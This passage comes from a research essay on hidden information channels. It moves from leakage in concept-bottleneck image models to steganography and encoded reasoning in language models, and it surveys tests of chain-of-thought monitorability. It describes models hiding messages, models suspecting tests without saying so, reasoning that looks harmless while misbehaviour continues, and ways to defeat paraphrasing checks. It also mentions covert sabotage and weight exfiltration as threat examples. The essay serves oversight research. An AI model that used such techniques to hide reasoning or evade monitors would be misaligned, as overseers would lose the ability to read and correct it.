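More surprisingly, the sequential label predictor, which wasn't trained on leaky scores, identified more birds from the joint models' scores than from the scores it was trained on. The researcher thinks joint training changed when a concept counts as present, and so stored part of the extra information in a form the label predictor could already use. If so, freezing the label predictor while the concept predictor trains wouldn't prevent leakage.

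The surplus information went mainly into concepts that rarely vary. The lower the entropy of a concept's labels, the more its joint scores tended to differ from the sequential ones, though how strongly varied considerably between models. The researcher attributes this to training using the channels that already carry the least information. A concept present in 1% of photographs carries only 0.08 bits, compared with one bit for a concept present in half of them.

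If the label predictor receives raw scores, the concept loss also penalizes leakage only weakly in rare concepts. Shifting the raw score of a well-calibrated concept by a small amount ε raises the average concept loss by about p(1 − p)ε²/2, where p is the probability that the concept is present. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even chance but only 0.0099 for a 1% chance, the same shift raises the loss about 25 times less for the rare concept. A verifier with limited time should therefore start with the concepts that are almost always absent, which are also the ones where high accuracy is least informative.

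The researcher then trained two models without the pretrained image network, and they did not store the surplus in the same way. This suggests that the similarity came from the shared starting point. But the new models were also much less accurate, so they may have learned too little for any similarity to appear. The researcher acknowledges that pretrained networks with different designs would make a better comparison.

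Swapping scores also failed as a remedy. Label predictors trained on scores from two different models made the same tradeoff between accuracy and correctability as ordinary ones, probably because a label predictor can detect which model produced the scores. Given a single concept vector, a small classifier could identify which of two models had produced it 82% to 98% of the time, even when both models had the same settings. The surplus information was similar enough for another model to use, but each model's scores still had a recognisable pattern. The label predictor can therefore learn a slightly different code for each model, but the pattern is also a trace of hidden information that someone could look for.

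From this, the researcher infers that if language models fine-tuned from a common base began to hide information in their text, they would probably do it in similar ways. Defences that rely on each model having a private code would then fail. One unfinished experiment on bird photographs is weak evidence for this. The models in it shared their pretrained features, their task and their concept labels, and what leaks in such models is often a natural feature of the image, like the slant and stroke of the handwritten digits. Two networks can find such a feature independently, but there is no obvious reason for two language models to settle on the same arbitrary convention, such as using "large" for yes and "big" for no.

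### Hidden transfer between language models

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, gives a more direct test of whether a shared starting point matters in text. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*). The student often becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

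Cloud and colleagues found this when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when they started from different random weights. They also gave a theoretical reason. If both start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any subject, moves the student's weights in roughly the same direction as the teacher's had moved.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) gives a more detailed account. The instruction to love cats acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and fine-tuning on the numbers installs a similar vector in the student. The vector changes what the model says about animals and also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in a way that differs between models. Adding a model's own vector made lists written by that model easier to predict,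 while vectors from OLMo, another open model, made lists written by Qwen harder to predict.

Later work has weakened this apparent support for the bird result. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what teacher and student had in common, mainly using small open models called Pythia. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a control group, and measured the size of the shift in those students.

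| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these shares is well above chance. So hidden transfer doesn't require a shared starting point, but in this test it was far stronger with one. The largest gains between different Pythia models often came after long fine-tuning that also damaged the student's general language ability, so they may overstate the effect in practice.

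Part of the signal is in how often the teacher used each number, rather than in a private code. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect survived in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% did in OLMo. Anyone who counted the numbers could see this part of the signal, even without knowing it was related to animals.

In another set-up, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, not just from the words the teacher chose. The preference then passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. Removing the animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced the transfer. The two set-ups differ much as soft and hard concepts do, because a full set of probabilities includes small differences that disappear when the teacher picks one word.

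The channel can carry arbitrary skills as well as traits such as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), the teacher first learns to predict the outputs of a small random neural network with 420 parameters, which no student could guess. The paper reports that students can pick up such a skill from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work found that the signal sits mostly at the rare points where teachers with different traits would pick different words, and that ignoring those points during training removes most of the transfer.

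The transfer can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that a student model that had acquired a strong preference for wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when its opening instructions matched those from fine-tuning, but in only 13% to 20% when they didn't. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so this limit isn't general.

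This evidence partly supports the researcher's inference. A shared starting point makes hidden information easier to pass between models. But a student acquires the trait by changing its weights over thousands of examples, whereas one bird model could use another's scores immediately. Nobody rewarded the teacher for communicating, so subliminal learning resembles leakage in sequential models more than a code that sender and receiver develop together. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* also reports that language models asked to hide messages generally needed help, such as agreeing on a scheme in advance. If copies of a model had a natural code ready to use, they should have less need to agree on one. So accidental leakage probably takes similar forms in related models, but there is little reason yet to expect the same of elaborate codes.

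Similar forms would also help the overseer. *artkpv's Shortform* suggests that a monitor sharing weights with the model it watches may be able to read that model's hidden content. The bird models make this plausible, because a label predictor from a separate training run could use their surplus without being told where it was.

### Where the likeness ends

Information is harder to hide in text than in concept scores because text consists of discrete words. A concept predictor can score fur 0.01 higher than tail, but a word either appears or it doesn't. Language models also usually pick each word partly at random, which adds errors to a message hidden in the word choices. Longer texts make up for some of this by spreading the same hidden bit over many choices. Suppose the bit shifts the odds of each choice between "big" and "large" from 50–50 to 60–40. One choice is weak evidence of the bit,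 but the majority over 101 such choices gives the right bit about 98% of the time.

Discrete words also make it harder for training to find a hidden code. In a jointly trained concept model, the training signal passes back through each concept score, so it can adjust the concept predictor to make the tiny shifts that help the label predictor. The signal can't pass back through a randomly sampled word. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives this as a reason to trust text more than internal vectors: reinforcement learning mostly searches among texts that the pretrained model might have written anyway, while a signal that passes straight through can push a representation towards something with no human meaning.

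Pretraining also makes it harder to hide messages in written reasoning. A concept unit gets its link to "black wing" only from the concept loss, whereas a language model's words already carry their ordinary meanings, because the model learned to predict what people write. Redwood Research's argument for treating written reasoning as readable depends on this. Later training can weaken the link between words and their ordinary meanings, though, and the autoencoders that drifted into gibberish or began with false summaries show that rewarding results does little to restore it. Redwood Research doesn't count text as readable in this sense once training has strongly optimised it to encode a model's internal state.

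A language model reads its own text, which makes hiding information easier. Two separate networks have to develop a code together, but a single network already has the wording habits that it will later encounter. If it tends to write "large" when it is leaning towards yes, it can use that word as evidence at every later step. The model can also build on what it has written over thousands of words, which lets it hide reasoning as well as individual messages.

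However, a language model needs hidden messages less than a concept predictor needs leakage. The model's answer can draw on the question directly, while in a strict bottleneck any missing information has to pass through the concept scores. Written reasoning is therefore more like a concept layer with a large side channel. On an easy question, the model can work out the answer internally and leave the real reasons unwritten, with no need for a hidden code. This becomes harder as the task gets longer, because a standard model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to produce a word. The pressure to use the text, whether openly or in code, should therefore be greatest on the hardest tasks.

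The last difference is that a language model has read about monitoring and can infer that someone may be checking its text, which favours hiding. The concept predictors in the bird models have no representation of the person who inspects them. A larger λ can lead them to a smaller leak, but only because a smaller leak is penalised less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder to Claude Opus 4.6 during 16 evaluations. On ten of them, more than 5% of the model's responses showed internal signs that it suspected a test, and on seven of those ten it never wrote this suspicion down. Their measure tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic, as it should, but it doesn't give reliable absolute rates.

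A language model that suspects it is being tested could in principle write differently, although suspecting a test isn't the same as hiding something from the tester. Training that penalises the content of its text could reward the model for writing differently when it expects a check. Liu and colleagues name such pressure on the text as a likely cause of encoded reasoning. A leaky bird model leaks in the same way whether or not anyone tests it, so a test that works on it still has to be tried on a model that can react to being tested.

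## Can written reasoning be tested in the same way?

Each test of a concept layer has a rough counterpart for text.

| Test of a concept layer | Counterpart for written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct a concept and see how the label changes | Edit a step and see whether the answer follows |
| Switch off the side channel | Make the model answer without writing any reasoning |
| Round each score to 0 or 1 | Have another model paraphrase the text |
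| Compare the information in a score with that in its true value | Compare what two readers can extract from the text |

The second pair reverses the test. A language model has a side channel, an internal route from question to answer that bypasses the written reasoning. Testers cannot switch it off without hiding the question, so they remove the written reasoning instead and measure how well the model answers without it.

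### Editing a step

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a written structure determines the answer. In one, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then gives the total. Flipping one of these true/false judgments changes the correct total by a known amount. The table averages the paper's published results for twelve models.

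| Task | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Checking facts through sub-questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output from a trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the drop from the first column to the last, which is 18 to 24 points on three of the tasks. Part of that drop is expected because passing two checks is harder than passing one. A model that always used its checklist but made random errors on 15% of checks would score 85% on each check and about 72% on both. Comparing the first two columns is fairer. By that comparison, the models often ignored edits to facts and code but rarely did so when grading.

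Grades from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, matched the edited checklist as often as its own, 83% of the time. On code, its answers matched its own structure 74% of the time but the edited one only 17% of the time. This may be because a grade requires adding up the checklist, whereas a strong model can work out a program's output from the program itself. When Somov and colleagues had an external tool compute the answer from the structure alone, the problem largely disappeared. The tool works like the label predictor in a strict bottleneck, since it never receives the original question.

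A model that ignores an edit must have another way to reach its answer. That doesn't prove it ignored the original text, because it might have detected the planted mistake and recalculated. The models followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them, which counts against this explanation. But the corrections applied only where a model had already made a mistake, so those questions were probably harder.

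*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the answer to change to a particular predicted one, because a drop in accuracy could mean that the edit confused the model. Even a perfect result does not rule out leakage, because editing one sentence leaves the rest of the text in place, along with any information hidden in its wording. Correcting a concept score, by contrast, replaces the whole number, including anything that leaked into it.

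### Removing the text

Liu and colleagues measure how much a model needs its text. If p is the probability of the model's answer with the text and q the probability without it, then

necessity = (ln p − ln q) / −(ln p + ln q).

The score is 0 when the text makes no difference and approaches 1 as q approaches 0. It isn't a proportion, so a smaller fall can give a higher score. A fall from 99% to 95% gives 0.67, while a fall from 50% to 10% gives 0.54. Liu and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing each model with an earlier version of itself.

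They also replace the text with reasoning of the same length about an unrelated puzzle. Writing gives a model extra computing time, and it might use that time without using the words, much as Park's label-free image model could predict classes from concepts with meaningless labels. Combining these two tests with paraphrasing should separate several faults:

| Model | Text removed | Text paraphrased | Unrelated text |
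|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Answer suffers | Little change | Answer suffers |
| Encoded reasoning | Answer suffers | Answer suffers | Answer suffers |
| Computes silently while writing | Answer suffers | Little change | Little change |
| Knows the answer beforehand | Little change | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

Liu and colleagues trained small models to have each fault, and the results broadly followed this pattern on three kinds of puzzle, although the paraphrasing signal weakened late in training on one of them. They warn that a model without these faults may still give unfaithful reasons, and that removing or replacing the text can disrupt a model that has none of them, just because the situation is unfamiliar.

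A verifier can also estimate how much reasoning *could* bypass the text. Redwood Research counts the longest chain of elementary operations between one piece of readable text and the next. For a standard network the count is roughly

layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17).

For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and room for 131,072 word fragments, this gives 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. A design that passed internal vectors forward for a thousand steps without converting them to text would multiply the figure by a thousand. Developers can calculate this figure before training starts, but it only gives an upper limit on the length of hidden reasoning, and a bias may need very little.

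### Can a monitor find the reason?

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI call a model monitorable to the extent that someone can predict a chosen property of its behaviour, and they published a set of evaluations for this. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three types of these evaluations, in which a monitor reads the reasoning and tries to identify an outside influence on the answer, the steps needed to solve the task, or a property of the final response.

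A common score for yes-or-no judgements is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor detects the property when it is present, and how often it correctly reports its absence. Rates of 80% and 90% give √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it never correctly reports an absence.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* ran six of these evaluations on 12 models and compared the scores with how well the models obeyed instructions about the wording of their reasoning. The relationship varied with the instruction and the evaluation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the public evaluations to a model that drafts many words in parallel. That model was about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, although it wrote less and Guan and colleagues had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI's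 frontier model GPT-6 Astra, whose system card dates from September 2026, is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors, for reasons that remain unclear.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that needs its written reasoning also reveals its reasons there. The model diagnosed thyroid disease, and they kept only cases in which it had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without writing. They then deleted one fact about the patient and measured how often the diagnosis was still right.

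If the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact contributed to at least (50 − 40)/50 = 20% of its correct answers, assuming that the other facts and chance don't produce more correct answers when the fact is present. The reasoning should then use the fact at least that often. The minimum was 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for a query about treatment with thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The reasoning almost never used either, although models often repeated the patient's details before starting to reason.

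Bürger and colleagues tested whether the fact bypassed the reasoning and affected only the final answer. They took reasoning written without the fact and inserted the fact at the point where the model had settled on its answer. This produced only 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence must act while the model is still reasoning.

That looks a lot like leakage, since the reasoning depends on the patient's sex without expressing it. But the experiment held fixed both the words and the internal states the model had computed for them, so either could carry the influence of the patient's sex. A useful next step would be to delete the patient's sex from the case, then give the case and the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model. Any remaining influence would have to come from the words.

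Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring becomes reliable when a model must devote many consecutive steps to the property being monitored. They think that earlier experiments by Emmons and colleagues, which found nearly perfect monitorability, probably met this condition. They tested models with at most 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks, so the failure rates they found may not apply to larger models or to deliberate misconduct.

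### Paraphrasing

Rounding a concept score works because a yes-or-no concept has only two legitimate values. Text has no fixed set of values to round to, so a paraphraser has to separate meaning from surplus features. It can remove some of the meaning or leave some of the surplus in place.

Anwar and colleagues tested this with summaries of loan applications. In their artificial data, an applicant's nationality determined the decision, and predictions from the finances alone could reach about 70% accuracy. They trained models to use six simple codes to hide nationality in a summary and later recover it. Every code gave perfect accuracy before the summaries were paraphrased. Each cell in the table below shows the accuracy for two codes after paraphrasing.

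| Where the code was | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Word choice or grammar | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

A model might put a code in the meaning of its reasoning by presenting the same job history as a strength for one group and a weakness for the other. Any paraphrase that keeps the meaning keeps this code, just as rounding keeps a code in the pattern of zeros and ones across many concepts. The 38% is also suspicious because it is well below chance. A paraphraser told to change the words may swap one synonym for its partner, which reverses a code in the word choice without erasing it.

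The heavy paraphraser also damaged ordinary content. A model comparing the versions judged that 84% of the heavy paraphraser's summaries preserved the content, against 97% of the light one's. In one summary, the heavy paraphraser changed a year's expenses to a month's, making them twelve times as large. Lower accuracy after paraphrasing therefore doesn't prove that a code existed.

This complicates a test that Anthropic uses to look for a code in a model's reasoning. Anthropic trains one copy of a base model on the reasoning and another on paraphrases of it, then compares the copies. According to Redwood Research, the two copies performed similarly in the test of Claude Mythos Preview. Anwar and colleagues point out that similar performance could mean that there was no code, that a code survived paraphrasing, or that the copies never learned to use it. If the second copy does worse, the paraphraser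 may just have removed useful reasoning.

Redwood Research notes that a model could reason covertly for a while and then write the result in plain words. A paraphrase at the end would preserve that result, so testers have to paraphrase the reasoning after every few steps. Doing this permanently would limit hidden reasoning more directly than an occasional test, but it would require a lot of extra computation, because the model would have to process the rewritten text each time.

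### What two readers can extract

Unlike a concept score, written reasoning has no true value whose information could be subtracted. Anwar and colleagues instead compare a reader who may know a code with one who doesn't.

Ordinary mutual information can't make this comparison. Encrypting a message with a reversible cipher leaves its information about the answer unchanged, although a reader without the key can no longer use it. Mutual information also fails when the question fully determines the answer, as in arithmetic. Once the question is known, no uncertainty remains, so even a perfect worked solution adds zero bits, though it still helps a reader who can't do the sum unaided.

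What matters is therefore how much a text improves the decisions of a reader with limited abilities. The definition works as follows:

1. Choose a task with known answers and a way to score performance, such as accuracy.
2. Find the best score that a reader can achieve on the task alone, and the best score with the text as well. The increase is the text's value to that reader.
3. Measure this value for the "receiver", who may know the code, and for a trusted "sentinel" of similar ability who doesn't. When the text is a model's own reasoning, the receiver is that model.
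4. Subtract the sentinel's value from the receiver's. A positive difference, called the steganographic gap, means that the receiver can use something in the text that the sentinel can't.

Dividing the gap by the receiver's value gives a normalised gap with a maximum of 1. The invented figures below show the calculation and what happens when the sentinel is too weak.

| Reader | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text | Value of text |
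|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel of equal ability | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| Weak sentinel | 10% | 55% | 45 points |

With the equal sentinel, the gap is 40 − 10 = 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75, so three quarters of the text's value is available only to the receiver. With the weak sentinel, the gap is −5 points. The text and its hidden content are the same, but the gap is smaller because the weak sentinel had more to gain from the plain parts.

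To check that the measure works as it should, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a series of coin flips, and some of the models used code words. A model with a larger codebook gained 0.52 in accuracy from its own text. A model with a smaller codebook gained 0.37 from the same text, so the normalised gap was 1 − 0.37/0.52 ≈ 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a model with no code words and about zero for a model identical to the first. Giving a sentinel more time to think reduced the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

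The measure also detected all six loan codes, including the two that were carried in the meaning and survived paraphrasing. The receiver was 27 to 52 points more accurate than a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries. One of the largest gaps was partly an artefact, because the sentinel scored 48% on summaries in an unfamiliar format but 65% when it first rewrote them in its own style. A positive gap can therefore result from a poorly prepared sentinel, and trying several capable ones helps to rule this out.

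In another experiment, the result depended on the task. A cipher that scrambled words but not numbers produced almost no gap when readers had to solve maths problems, but a large one when they had to find remarks about being tested. An auditor who used only the maths problems would have missed the hidden remarks. The measure can also miss a message if it affects behaviour only later, or if the receiver deliberately does badly in the test.

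The measure's most important limitation is that it misses open leakage. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries that were negative in tone for one nationality and positive for another, without mentioning nationality. The trained model and an ordinary one both predicted the loan decision from these summaries with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The summaries aren't steganographic by this definition, because any capable reader can use their tone. They still leak information, and a monitor searching for mentions of nationality would find nothing. In the experiment that inspired this one, much longer training turned a similar open signal into a private code, so a gap of zero can change as training continues.

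### Reading the model's internal state

Someone with access to a model's weights can try to recover its reasoning from its internals instead of relying on the text it writes. Fang and Marks (*Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, 2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a simple letter-substitution cipher and its answers in plain English. They then tried to recover the reasoning without using the cipher's key.

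Their main tool, the logit lens, converts the network's internal state at an intermediate layer into a word, as if that layer were the last. While the model was writing an enciphered word, the lens often returned the English word. This worked best about three quarters of the way through the network. A small language model turned these words into readable sentences, and a larger one compared the sentences with the true reasoning. Keeping only the words the lens produced with high confidence improved the reconstruction substantially.

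The test used 50 short questions, such as one asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born. The conditions were also favourable, because each enciphered word had an exact English equivalent and light fine-tuning probably left most of the model's English representations intact. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not match English words at all. Readable reasoning that appears in the lens's output but not in the text is valuable evidence. If the lens returns nothing, the reasoning may be absent or may take a form that the lens can't translate.

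### Training on the tests

The main objection to all these tests is that developers will be tempted to train on them. If they do, a good score is weaker evidence of how a model normally reaches its answers, as with image models trained on concept corrections.

Somov and colleagues found that training models to follow edited structures substantially improved their scores on the editing test. This helps someone who wants to control the answer by editing a checklist, but the higher scores are little evidence that an unedited checklist explains the answer.

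Training on the content of reasoning is riskier. Liu and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that penalising "bad thoughts" led models to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave. Paraphrasing tests can also be defeated. Redwood Research describes how someone could train a system to convert internal states into sentences that survive rewording, and so pass the test, but have nothing to do with the model's real reasoning.

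Using a test in training isn't always harmful. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to shrink the steganographic gap while preserving the receiver's answers, and it succeeded by making the text more useful to the sentinel. They didn't train the writer, so it had no new incentive to hide information. Rewarding the writer for a small gap could instead teach it to do worse deliberately when it acts as the receiver. Enforcing a property directly also helps. For example, an external tool that receives only the checklist can't use the original question, whatever the model has learned. Without such a safeguard, developers need some tests that they don't use to train models or choose between them.

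### What a negative result allows a monitor to conclude

Monitoring doesn't require written reasoning to be completely faithful. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) requires only that a model can't reason about dangerous capabilities without the monitor detecting it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly requires the text to contain, in readable form, any reasoning that a harmful action needs.

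Suppose a monitor reads a model's reasoning and finds no harmful plan. To conclude that the model probably made no such plan while writing it, the monitor needs evidence that the plan is too long to work out without text, that the model can't disguise it, and that a reader would recognise it. Tests in which the model writes no reasoning address the first condition, and planted examples address the third. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) addresses the second. It found that models learned to reason covertly much less readily than to hide messages, except on one unusually convenient task, though it applied its strongest training methods only to models below the frontier.

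The conclusion applies to plans but not to influences on the model's answers. In the thyroid experiment, a monitor could read all the reasoning the model needed and still not learn that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis. Ruling out such an influence requires changing the patient's sex in the input and measuring whether the answers change.

The number of tests also limits what testing can show. If 300 independent trials reveal no hidden reasoning, and the test would always have caught it, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the test catches only half of all cases, the limit doubles to about 2%, which would allow up to 20,000 cases in a million uses. These limits hold only if the model behaves the same way in trials as in use, and further training requires new trials.

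How much this matters depends on how often a model must reason covertly to cause harm. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that can do serious damage only by subtly sabotaging many research papers, with careful thought each time. Comparing its work with and without its reasoning paraphrased, on a random sample of papers, might expose the sabotage. A model that needed covert reasoning only once, to copy its weights to an outside computer, could pass every such check beforehand.
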